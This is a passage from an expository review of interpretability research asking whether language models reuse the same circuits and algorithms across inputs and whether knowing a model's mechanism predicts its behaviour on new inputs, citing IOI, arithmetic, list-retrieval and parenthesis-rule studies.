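Researchers can compare networks to estimate how much solutions to a task vary. If many networks trained in different ways learn the same algorithm, the next one probably will too, so researchers can start from the existing interpretation. If small changes in training lead to different algorithms, researchers need to examine each network separately.

Drawing conclusions about two inputs to a single network is harder. In the Pizza table, the sum 0 + 1 gets most of its score from frequency 1, while 2 + 6 gets most from frequency 2. Deleting the first circle would remove about half the score of 0 + 1 but only about an eighth of the score of 2 + 6. The network runs the same algorithm on both sums but relies on its parts to different degrees. Measures such as distance irrelevance don't show this difference because they give one number for the whole network.

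The algorithm might also differ between inputs. Zhong and colleagues suspect that some networks use the Clock at certain frequencies and the Pizza at others. In such a network, the answer for two inputs that lie opposite each other on the Pizza circles would depend mainly on the Clock circles, while both kinds of circle would contribute for other pairs. Classifying the whole network as a Clock or a Pizza would hide this difference.

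To support a claim that a model processes two inputs alike, researchers have to compare those inputs inside that model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study in which Feucht and co-workers did this. They found that Llama-3.1-8B reuses one compact circuit for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This supports trusting the model on new sums of these kinds, but only to the extent that the circuit stays active and continues to control the output. Finding the same circuit in a second model would make it more likely that a third has one, but would not be evidence that Llama uses its own circuit for a sum phrased in an unfamiliar way.

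## Can one model switch algorithms while using the same parts?

The three-step IOI algorithm discards every repeated name and outputs the one that remains. A prompt that repeats both names leaves no name to output. GPT-2 small still usually gets such prompts right, and it seems to use the same attention heads as when only one name is repeated.

### Repeating both names

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this with two variants of the usual prompt. DoubleIO inserts "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so both names occur twice. TripleIO adds "Mary sat on a bench" to that, so Mary occurs three times and John twice. Discarding the most frequent name would give "John" as the answer to TripleIO.

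They ran the full model on 200 prompts of each type. They also ran the original circuit with everything outside it ablated. The table gives the average lead of "Mary" over "John" in logits. The last column is for larger circuits they built afterwards.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
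| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model prefers "Mary" on all three prompt types. On DoubleIO, Nainani and colleagues report this preference as about 89%. That figure matches the average lead of 2.12 converted to a probability, so it is probably not the percentage of prompts the model answered correctly. The same conversion gives 97% for the usual prompt and 77% for TripleIO. Each extra mention of Mary weakens the preference, but not enough to change the answer.

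Oddly, the isolated circuit outperforms the full model on both variants, and by a wide margin on TripleIO. A circuit is supposed to explain what the model does, so one that performs much better than the model is a flawed explanation.

The cause is the ablation. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path into the heads that detect repetition. This does no harm on the usual prompts, where John is the only repeated name. On DoubleIO, however, the ablation cuts those heads off from the second "Mary", so they can signal only that John is repeated. The S-Inhibition Heads then steer the Name Mover Heads away from John, and the circuit outputs "Mary". The researchers have in effect supplied the answer by choosing which connections to cut. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label S2 for the subject's second occurrence.

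Nothing similar happens in the full model, where S-Inhibition head 6 in layer 8 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, the same head attends more than twice as much to "John". The circuit's high scores on the variants are therefore not evidence for the circuit or the algorithm. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) applies a stricter standard to the IOI task, requiring a circuit to agree with the model both on prompts the model gets right and on prompts it gets wrong.

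To find out what the full model does, Nainani and colleagues restored some of the connections. Adding ten edges from the second "Mary" brought the circuit closest to the model on DoubleIO, and adding ten more from the third "Mary" brought it closest on TripleIO. Both new circuits contain the same 26 heads as the original. Their edge overlap with the original is 92% for DoubleIO (110 of 120 edges) and 85% for TripleIO (110 of 130).

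The method partly determines these percentages, since the researchers started from the old circuit and added to it. But they also searched the whole model for heads that directly affect the output, and found the same Name Mover Heads and no important new ones. The S-Inhibition Heads were also the same. This is good evidence that the circuits share heads, though the new circuits recover only 77% and 79% of the model's lead, while the original circuit recovers 90% on the usual prompts.

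### What the shared heads leave open

The model answers prompts for which the stated algorithm gives no answer, so finding the same heads in use did not confirm that the model runs that algorithm. At least two other rules fit the results.

Several heads may each lower a name's score by some amount, rather than discard the name outright, and the model then outputs whichever name scores higher. On the usual prompt, only John's score would drop, so the result would be the same as with the three steps. On DoubleIO, both scores would drop, but John's would drop more, because two of the S-Inhibition Heads attend mostly to him even in the full model. If so, GPT-2 small runs one algorithm on all three prompt types, and the three-step description was too coarse.

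The model might also avoid the name it read last. John is the last name mentioned in all three prompt types, so they cannot rule this out.

Nainani and colleagues found that the full model and the DoubleIO circuit both do better when Mary is the first name in the prompt. They trace this to head 2 in layer 2, which attends mainly to whichever name comes first, and suggest that the choice between the two repeated names happens there. The direction of the effect is puzzling because this head feeds the heads that mark a name as repeated, so more attention to Mary should make the model avoid answering "Mary". The researchers leave the mechanism to future work.

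*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from the study that circuits can be reused across prompt variants, but that no one should assume they will or won't be reused in a new setting.

### One head, two opposed signals

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, compare both which parts communicate and what they pass on. Their method, ACC++, starts with one case where a head attends to a particular word. It splits the vectors that the head compares into contributions from earlier components, each along a single direction. It then removes the largest contributions one at a time until the head no longer attends to that word. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention. Repeating this for the earlier heads gives a circuit for a single prompt, so differences between prompts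 aren't averaged away.

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are sensitive to different changes in indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. Circuits were traced in both models for prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, Kelly. In the other order, "Kelly and Jack", the answer is the first name. The circuits from GPT-2 small fell into two clean groups by name order, and wording made no clear difference. The circuits from Pythia-160M fell into many small groups by wording.

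Much of the split in GPT-2 small comes from one Name Mover Head, head 9 in layer 9. It copies the correct name to the output in both groups, but the signals that direct it point in partly opposite directions. When the answer comes second, four heads write the same feature onto "Kelly". Franco and colleagues label this feature "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer comes first, the Name Mover Head relies on vaguer cues about sentence structure.

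Franco and colleagues treat this as two mechanisms for finding the name, but a simpler reading is that the model may have one variable for whether the answer is the first or the second name, with its two values stored in opposite directions. A comparison of prompts with different answers would then find opposed signals even though the algorithm is the same. Wang and colleagues had already found that the S-Inhibition Heads transmit a position signal, and Sutter and colleagues used linear maps to find a variable for name order in a trained Pythia model. An interchange intervention could decide between the two readings. If swapping the signal between prompts of different orders reliably makes the model pick the other name, one variable is enough to explain the opposed signals.

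The feature labels don't settle the question, because one language model wrote them and another judged them. In a statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that fit better than chance. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations "suggestive but not conclusive".

Their multilingual experiment distinguishes heads from signals more clearly. mGPT, a model trained on many languages, uses many of the same components for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits group first by name order and then by language, because some signals are specific to a language. More closely related languages have more similar circuits, though four languages give only six pairs to compare. The model uses the same parts for Spanish and French if "parts" means heads, but only partly the same ones if the term includes feature directions.

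### Parts that every task needs

Shared components are even weaker evidence of a shared algorithm if unrelated tasks share them too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters for six tasks, including two-digit addition, IOI and school science questions. For each of 1,000 inputs per task, they kept the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect on the answer. A task's circuit consists of the components kept on at least half of its inputs.

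They then measured consistency and specificity. Consistency is the share of a single input's circuit that the task's circuit covers. Specificity is how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's. They took both measurements on whole heads and MLPs and on single neurons, using two methods to estimate effects (EAP-IG and RelP).

| Unit | Median coverage, EAP-IG / RelP | Extra loss from own circuit, EAP-IG / RelP |
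|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | 89% / 78% | 0.7 / 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

A model uses mostly the same heads and MLPs on every input of a task, but ablating the head-and-MLP circuit for science questions hurts performance on addition about as much as ablating the one for addition. Circuits of neurons are specific to their tasks, but few neurons recur from one input to the next. Finding that a model uses the same components on two inputs therefore isn't enough to tell which task it is doing or which algorithm it is using.

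The result depends heavily on whole MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. Removing a whole MLP may damage almost anything the model does. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small consists entirely of attention heads, 26 in total, and Li and Subramani's finding does not show that these heads are equally unspecific. Addition was a partial exception, because ablating the components that belong only to its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

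Measured overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. A researcher could therefore find more overlap between the circuits for addition and science questions than between two addition circuits found by different methods.

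Li and Subramani criticize earlier studies that treated shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. One of these, by Merullo and co-workers, found a 78% overlap between the heads GPT-2 Medium uses for IOI and those it uses for questions about colored objects. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, that study also has evidence from interventions that the two tasks share steps, which makes its case stronger than overlap alone would.

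### Arithmetic from many small rules

Arithmetic is the easiest place to understand the mismatch between components and neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =". They describe the results mainly for Llama3-8B, which treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token. A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the final position. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer.

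About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for this. Most of them respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and many raise the logits of the answers that fit. Suppose one neuron favors results between 150 and 180, another favors results ending in 8, and a third favors results with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also satisfies the third. Adding up contributions from many neurons gives the right answer without borrowing digits or subtracting column by column.

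Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern and confirmed the match by ablation. Removing the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. Removing the neurons for several patterns that apply to a given problem did much more harm than removing the same number of neurons for patterns that do not apply. Two subtractions can therefore use the same layers but depend on different neurons within them.

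Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of a robust algorithm. The boundary is less sharp than that suggests, because the small networks trained on modular addition also narrow down the answer with several partial criteria and add up the scores. Their criteria are more regular, though, and one formula describes what every frequency contributes. In Llama3-8B, each neuron has its own rule, and some fail to respond to inputs that fit their pattern. Nikankin and colleagues expected fewer neurons to apply to problems the model gets wrong, but slightly more did, and in total they gave the correct answer only somewhat less support.

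In a follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether these neurons do the same work when the problem looks different. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats and mostly followed the same patterns in each. For calculations that a model solved in one format but not in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

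Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures come from different activations in one shared circuit. Their evidence supports this for the last stage of the calculation. But they copied activations at the final position, from the layers where the answer first becomes readable, so those activations may have already contained much of the answer. They don't show that the model extracts numbers from a word problem the same way it does from an equation. They also cite a study by Mamidanna and co-workers in which the heads that bring the numbers to the final position worked on simple prompts but failed on word problems and code. A model may well use different parts to read word problems and equations but the same parts to solve them.

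Researchers disagree about the heuristic account. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts it with evidence for more orderly procedures, including a version of the Clock in mid-sized language models and heads that pass on carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity and round it imprecisely. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) objects that detecting carries inside a model with a classifier doesn't show that the model uses them, and says models probably combine abstract reasoning and heuristics.

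Some of these accounts may each be right for different inputs. Nikankin and colleagues point out that Llama reads several digits as one token, whereas column addition requires separate digits. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn a different procedure.

### Three ways to look up an item in a list

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) measured how several mechanisms contribute when models answer questions about lists of pairs, such as which person likes which food. Earlier studies had concluded that a model finds the position of the relevant clause in the list and retrieves the item from there. Most of that evidence came from lists of two or three clauses.

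Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider two further possibilities. A model could keep the name in the question and look for the clause that contains it (the lexical mechanism), or it could hold a pointer that leads directly to the answer (the reflexive mechanism). The pointer is useful for questions like "Who loves tea?" after "Tim loves tea". A transformer's vector for a word draws only on that word and earlier ones, so the vector for "Tim" can't record that he loves tea, but the vector for "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim".

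All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed interchange interventions in which they lead to different answers. In the base prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, in that order, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the activations at the final position from the source into the base.

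| What the copied activations carry | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Position of the clause (second) | jam |
| Name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| Pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

The model would also answer "pie" if it had already retrieved the answer before the swap. The swaps in the copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues had this weakness. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ruled this out by using a source whose answer, such as "cod", does not occur in the base. The model did not output that answer after a swap at the chosen layer, but did after a swap one layer later, so the activations at the chosen layer contained a pointer whose target was not in the base.

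With 20 clauses, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from neighboring clauses. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered most there, and their relative contributions depended on whether the answer came early or late within its clause. Position became less reliable in the middle as the lists grew. This pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

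To describe the mixture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score of clause *i*:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*_pos · *G*(*i*; *P*) + *w*_lex(*L*) · [*i* = *L*] + *w*_ref(*R*) · [*i* = *R*].

*P*, *L* and *R* are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. A bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. *G* is a bell curve centered on *P*, so the positional mechanism also supports neighboring clauses. The curve is wider when *P* is in the middle of the list. The researchers fitted the weights to the results of swaps in Gemma-2-2B and tested the formula on combinations of *P*, *L* and *R* that they had not used for fitting.

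The formula averaged 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. Position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating all clauses as equally likely. Leaving out the lexical term made almost no difference when the answer came first in its clause, but lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer came last.

Rai and colleagues found that transfer failed between early and late positions in a similar list, which left open whether the steps differed or only the heads. A finding by Gur-Arieh and colleagues helps to interpret this failure. They examined a later-tuned version of the same model and found that the steps themselves change in importance along the list.

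The three mechanisms share some parts. In Gemma-2-2B, all three signals arrive at the final position in the same few layers. Earlier in the network, the pointer takes effect in layers 6 to 12 and the other two signals in layers 12 to 19. The researchers swapped whole activation vectors, so they did not establish whether the same heads read all three signals.

### Does "the algorithm" name one thing?

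One could describe the mixture as three algorithms, or as a single algorithm that adds up three scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the second description, in which the model runs the same algorithm for the first clause and the tenth but weights the scores differently. Neither description is wrong, but the second is informative only because the formula specifies how the weights depend on position.

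To count as one algorithm, a mixture or a branch needs a rule for when each procedure applies, and the rule has to hold for inputs that researchers did not use to find it. Without this requirement, any two procedures could count as one. We could describe the small transformers in the two-cue control by Bayat Makou and colleagues as running a single algorithm that reads the cue and then copies or recalls, but a similar description would fit a model that did something entirely different after each of a hundred cues.

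By this standard, the retrieval formula is a partial success. It predicts held-out combinations within lists of 20 clauses, but it needs 44 fitted numbers, most of them for particular positions in a list of that length. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler text between the clauses, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became less precise. To apply the formula to longer lists or documents, someone would have to measure the weights again or find out how they change. Nobody has a comparable formula for DoubleIO, so it is unclear whether GPT-2 small weighs the same signals differently there or follows another rule.

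None of these studies found exactly the same parts carrying out two different algorithms, and there is reason to expect such cases to be rare. A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, and each head acts once at each position, so it can't switch algorithms by reordering its parts, as a pupil can when she uses the same beads for column addition and for counting up. If the transformer's algorithm changes between two inputs, the change has to appear in which components matter or in what they receive and pass on. A model can use all the same heads on two inputs and still run different algorithms, but this is much less likely if the heads also exchange the same signals.

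## Does knowing a network's algorithm predict its behavior on new inputs?

The argument for trusting a network on untested inputs is that it solved the tested ones with a correct algorithm, so it will solve the new ones too. We trust a pupil's arithmetic for similar reasons. If she has correctly added hundreds of pairs of whole numbers in columns, we expect her to get the next pair right, because column addition works for any two whole numbers and she will presumably use it again.

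### What the argument assumes

The conclusion needs three further premises, and the pupil can break any of them.

1. The new input meets the algorithm's assumptions. Lining up two numbers at their last digits works for whole numbers, but it turns 4.75 + 3.8 into 5.13 instead of 8.55.
2. She still uses the algorithm. For 47 + 2, she may count up instead.
3. She carries it out correctly. She may forget to carry.

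Knowing the algorithm helps most with the first premise. Anyone who knows how the pupil lines up her numbers can predict that she will get 4.75 + 3.8 wrong and write 5.13. But they can't predict from column addition alone that she will switch to counting on one sum or forget a carry on another.

A small formula keeps the premises apart. Let *u* be the share of new inputs on which the network uses the algorithm. Of those inputs, let *v* be the share that meets the algorithm's assumptions, and of these, let *e* be the share on which the network executes it correctly. Let *d* be the network's accuracy when it does something else. If a failed assumption or a slip in execution always produces a wrong answer, then

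accuracy = *u* · *v* · *e* + (1 − *u*) · *d*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *u* and *v* are 1 and *e* is 0.99 on familiar inputs, so the network is 99% accurate. On new inputs, *u* is 0.8, *v* is 0.95, *e* is 0.98 and *d* is 0.3. Accuracy is then 0.745 + 0.06, or about 80%. If *u* drops to 0.5, accuracy drops to about 62%, although the algorithm is as correct as before. We can work out *v* by comparing the inputs with the algorithm's assumptions, but the other three depend on the network.

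Researchers may use a network's internals to predict which rule it follows on a new kind of input, or to predict whether it will answer a particular input correctly. If we know that a network follows a rule on 80% of new inputs, we still don't know which 20% are the exceptions.

Even identifying the algorithm can be hard, because several algorithms may fit the familiar inputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a system that learned to translate into Spanish from texts in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the system choose the masculine article could stand for "doctor" or for "male". Both readings fit every familiar sentence, but they lead to different predictions for a woman who is a doctor. Lee and colleagues argue that only sentences where the two readings differ can show which one is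 right.

### Two rules that agree on every familiar input

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses, using training data deliberately designed to fit two rules. Every acceptable string, such as "(())", had as many closing as opening parentheses and was properly nested. Every other string had neither property. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly either by counting parentheses or by checking their nesting.

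A string like "())(" has two opening and two closing parentheses, but the second closing parenthesis has no earlier opening parenthesis to match. A model that counts parentheses accepts the string, while a model that checks nesting rejects it. The researchers kept such strings out of the training data and tested the models on 1,000 of them.

The models had one to three layers and differed in number of heads, weight decay, starting weights and order of training examples. Each classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the new strings, 66 models accepted everything, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90%, but only three rejected all of them. Li and colleagues describe rule-following as categorical because the models' judgments form clusters. But most of the two-layer and three-layer models fell between the extremes, so describing a model as following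 one rule is often only an approximation.

Eighteen one-layer models instead accepted a new string if its first symbol was an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it would have accepted half of the ones they had to reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned the rule early in training and later suppressed it, but only on familiar inputs. A researcher who had correctly established that one of these models counts parentheses on familiar strings would have predicted that it accepts all the new ones, but the model would have rejected about 55% of them. Here the second premise fails for a whole class of inputs.

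### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues tried to predict each model's rule from its attention heads, using only familiar strings. The models classify a string at a marker that follows its last symbol, so the researchers recorded which positions each head attends to from that marker. A position violates the nesting rule if the string up to and including it has more closing than opening parentheses. In "())(", only the third position violates the rule.

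A head counted as hierarchical if its attention separated violating from non-violating positions on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both. Some of these heads, called violation-detecting heads, always attend more to the violating positions. Others, called sign-matching heads, do so only when the last position is a violation, and otherwise attend more to the non-violating positions. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching kind.

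A hierarchical head was a good sign that a model had learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. But only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had such a head. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule.

The second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. A model can do this by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same question for "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", but they give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", whereas the correct question begins with "Does". All the models were perfect on familiar sentences, where the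 two rules give the same result.

Here the researchers looked for heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary just before the question begins. They found at least one in 59 of the 79 models. Of those 59, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 40% of the 20 models without such a head. But the 76% is only somewhat higher than the rate for all 79 models, since the reported figures imply that about 53 of them, or 67%, followed the rule.

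Li and colleagues also tested the parenthesis predictions on held-out models. They scored each predictor by AUROC, which is how often it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The first predictor was whether a model had a hierarchical head. The second used general statistics about attention, such as how much of it goes to the end of the string. The third, included for comparison, used only each model's depth, number of heads and weight decay.

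| Predictor | Held-out models, familiar settings | Held-out models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

As long as the predictor was trained on other models with similar settings, the settings were more informative than anything inside the model, partly because 90 of the 270 models had a single layer and none of those learned nesting. The internals were more informative only when the researchers held out every model with a given combination of depth and weight decay. In the question task, where all the models had the same settings, the head scored 0.76 and the attention statistics scored 0.72.

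These results are promising for predicting a model's rule, but they depend on two conditions that rarely hold for someone assessing a single large model. Li and colleagues knew which rules were possible, and they could check on many similar models whether a head was a reliable sign of the rule.

### A head can be a sign of a rule without supporting it

To test whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head in the parenthesis models attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the badly nested strings, so their attention had supported the rule. But models with sign-matching heads rejected more of them, which means their attention patterns had interfered with the rule, even though having such a head made a model more likely to follow it. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern,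 or ablating one head at a time, gave similar results.

The evidence against the sign-matching heads is less direct than this suggests, because the reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their behavior on the new strings. For their predictions, they had classified heads by their behavior on familiar strings, and under that classification, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violating positions on the new ones. In the question task, ablation changed average performance on new sentences by less than a percentage point. Li and colleagues therefore call the reversal a "proof of existence" and don't claim that it is typical.

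Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why a head that works against a rule can be a sign of it. Sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The first is possible because a head can separate violating positions from the others only if the model has already identified the violations, and the model can use that information elsewhere. The head would then be evidence about the model's algorithm even if it played no useful part in it.

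Li and colleagues therefore aim at Marr's computational and algorithmic levels and leave open how the parts implement the rule. Lee and colleagues are more skeptical of such evidence. They argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that attention patterns meet none of these criteria. The parenthesis results are a counterexample to the claim that attention patterns aren't predictive, at least for small models and known rules.

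The ablations also show that testing a network's parts only on familiar inputs can hide how much those parts matter on new ones. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on new strings. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of only 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

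### Testing whether the algorithm is in use on one input

None of this lets us predict which strings a model will get wrong. If a model rejects 90% of the badly nested strings, knowing that it has a head doesn't help us identify the 10% it accepts. Huang and colleagues address this second kind of prediction. They start from the common assumption that a model succeeds at a task if and only if it has a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm. In the formula, this means setting *v* and *e* to 1 and *d* to 0. Accuracy then equals *u*, and detecting whether the model uses the algorithm on an input is equivalent to detecting whether its answer is right.

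They tested the idea mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with five tasks:

- naming the person who appears only once in an IOI sentence
- judging whether a price lies between two limits
- naming the country of a city
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects
- refusing to identify a passage from *Harry Potter* after an instruction not to discuss the books

The researchers made two changes to each task that lower the model's accuracy but leave the correct method the same, such as replacing English names with Chinese ones or adding typos. This produced ten altered settings.

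Their main method, counterfactual simulation, builds on interchange interventions. In the IOI task, the algorithm's key variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. The method has four steps:

1. On ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly, use distributed alignment search to find the directions that hold this variable.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and record its activations along those directions.
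3. Patch them into a run on one of the ordinary prompts and check whether the output is the one the algorithm predicts.
4. Repeat this with more ordinary prompts. The more often the prediction holds, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

For example, suppose a prompt names two Chinese poets and the model answers with the second. The researchers patch the recorded activations from that prompt into one about Ann and Bob, for which the correct answer is Ann. If the activations hold the value "second", the output should change to Bob. If the output stays the same, the model probably reached its answer about the poets in some other way, and the method gives that answer a lower score.

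In this version, the expected value comes from the model's own answer, so nobody has to know the correct answer. Huang and colleagues also allow the expected value to come from the prompt. For IOI, that requires working out where the correct name is, and anyone who can do this could compare that name with the model's answer directly.

The second method, value probing, takes less compute because it doesn't need a separate run for each ordinary prompt. It trains a linear classifier on the ordinary prompts to read the variable's value from the same directions. On a new prompt, the score is the classifier's probability for the most likely value. If the activations lie near the boundary between "first" and "second", the score is low, and the method predicts an error. Value probing doesn't test whether the value affects the model's output on the new prompt.

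Huang and colleagues compared both methods with two standard ones. The first uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own output. The second trains a classifier to tell right from wrong answers using the activations at the last token of the prompt, so it needs examples of wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, for five of the ten altered settings. Where a method has several versions, it shows the best available result.

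| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Simulation | Value probing | Confidence | Last-token classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.611 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Price limits, another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.777 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Country of a city, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.939 | 0.691 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
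| Refusal, longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.860 | 0.846 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

Simulation did best in eight of the ten settings. Value probing was competitive only occasionally, which suggests that finding a clear value inside the model is weaker evidence than showing that the value controls an output.

Knowledge of the mechanism was most useful when the inputs changed. On ordinary prompts, simulation was clearly ahead only on IOI and countries. The last-token classifier outperformed it on price limits (0.955 against 0.907) and refusals (0.940 against 0.919), as did confidence on MMLU.

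In another experiment on cities, the model saw two solved examples before each question, both with cities from the same country. Its accuracy was 89% with examples from Vietnam and 72% with examples from Suriname. The best confidence measure was also worse at predicting which answers were wrong in the Suriname case, scoring 0.739 compared with 0.933 for Vietnam, while simulation scored about 0.93 in both.

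### What these scores say about the algorithm

A network can get an answer wrong while using the algorithm or right without using it, so even a perfect test for the algorithm would mispredict some answers. With the invented numbers from the start of this section, such a test would have an AUROC of only 0.82. The AUROC of 0.997 on IOI sentences with Chinese names therefore suggests that, on this task, Llama almost always answers correctly when the name-position variable is correct and almost always answers incorrectly when it isn't.

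Simulation also tests where the model carries out the algorithm, because it patches activations only at the places and along the directions that the researchers found on ordinary prompts. If Llama stored the position of a Chinese name somewhere else, it could follow the same steps and answer correctly, but simulation would predict a mistake. The high scores suggest that this seldom happened. They support the prediction that a model will be right if it uses the same algorithm in the same place, but they don't show how well it would do if it used that algorithm in a different place.

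The choice of variable also matters. In general, directions that did better on interchange interventions also predicted correct answers better. But Huang and colleagues found some directions in earlier layers that passed the interchange test and still predicted errors poorly on altered prompts. They think the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. Similarly, checking that the pupil has copied both numbers onto the page would barely help us predict whether she will forget a carry.

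The tests cover only part of the original argument. Huang and colleagues chose changes that leave the task's correct method intact, so the first premise held by design. A model could pass the simulation test and still give a wrong answer if it faithfully uses an algorithm on inputs for which that algorithm is wrong.

### When nobody knows the algorithm

Simulation requires a proposed algorithm, and earlier studies had supplied at least part of one for all five tasks. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues used only a small part, a mechanism for selecting one of the options, because questions about international law and abstract algebra share little except their multiple-choice format. Checking this mechanism can show that the model failed to pick an option in the usual way, but it probably can't show that the model made a mistake in the algebra.

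This may explain why simulation scored lower than confidence on ordinary MMLU questions, at 0.785 against 0.810. Simulation scored higher than confidence when Huang and colleagues added a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A". That option plausibly disturbs the selection step, the only step simulation can check. They conclude that even a partial mechanism can help with prediction, and the MMLU results are consistent with this, though the advantage is small.

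For harder reasoning, there isn't even a partial algorithm to start from. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition on olympiad mathematics. Each entry receives a problem, a model that has solved it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. The entry must predict whether the model will also solve the changed versions or fail on most of them. This question falls between the other two because it concerns one model's behavior on variations of a single problem.

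The organizers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, on a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. A classifier that reads the model's activations reached at most 58%, and one that uses signals of the model's confidence while it reasons reached 69%. The reported spreads are 7.5 and 10 percentage points, respectively, so the first result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Neither method checks for a particular algorithm, so the results don't count against predicting behavior from mechanisms, but they do show how little there is to predict from when the mechanism is unknown.

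### Two correct algorithms that fail differently

Even when a network still uses a correct algorithm, it can execute it incorrectly. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 shuffles, giving the order after each one. They found evidence of two algorithms, both correct in principle.

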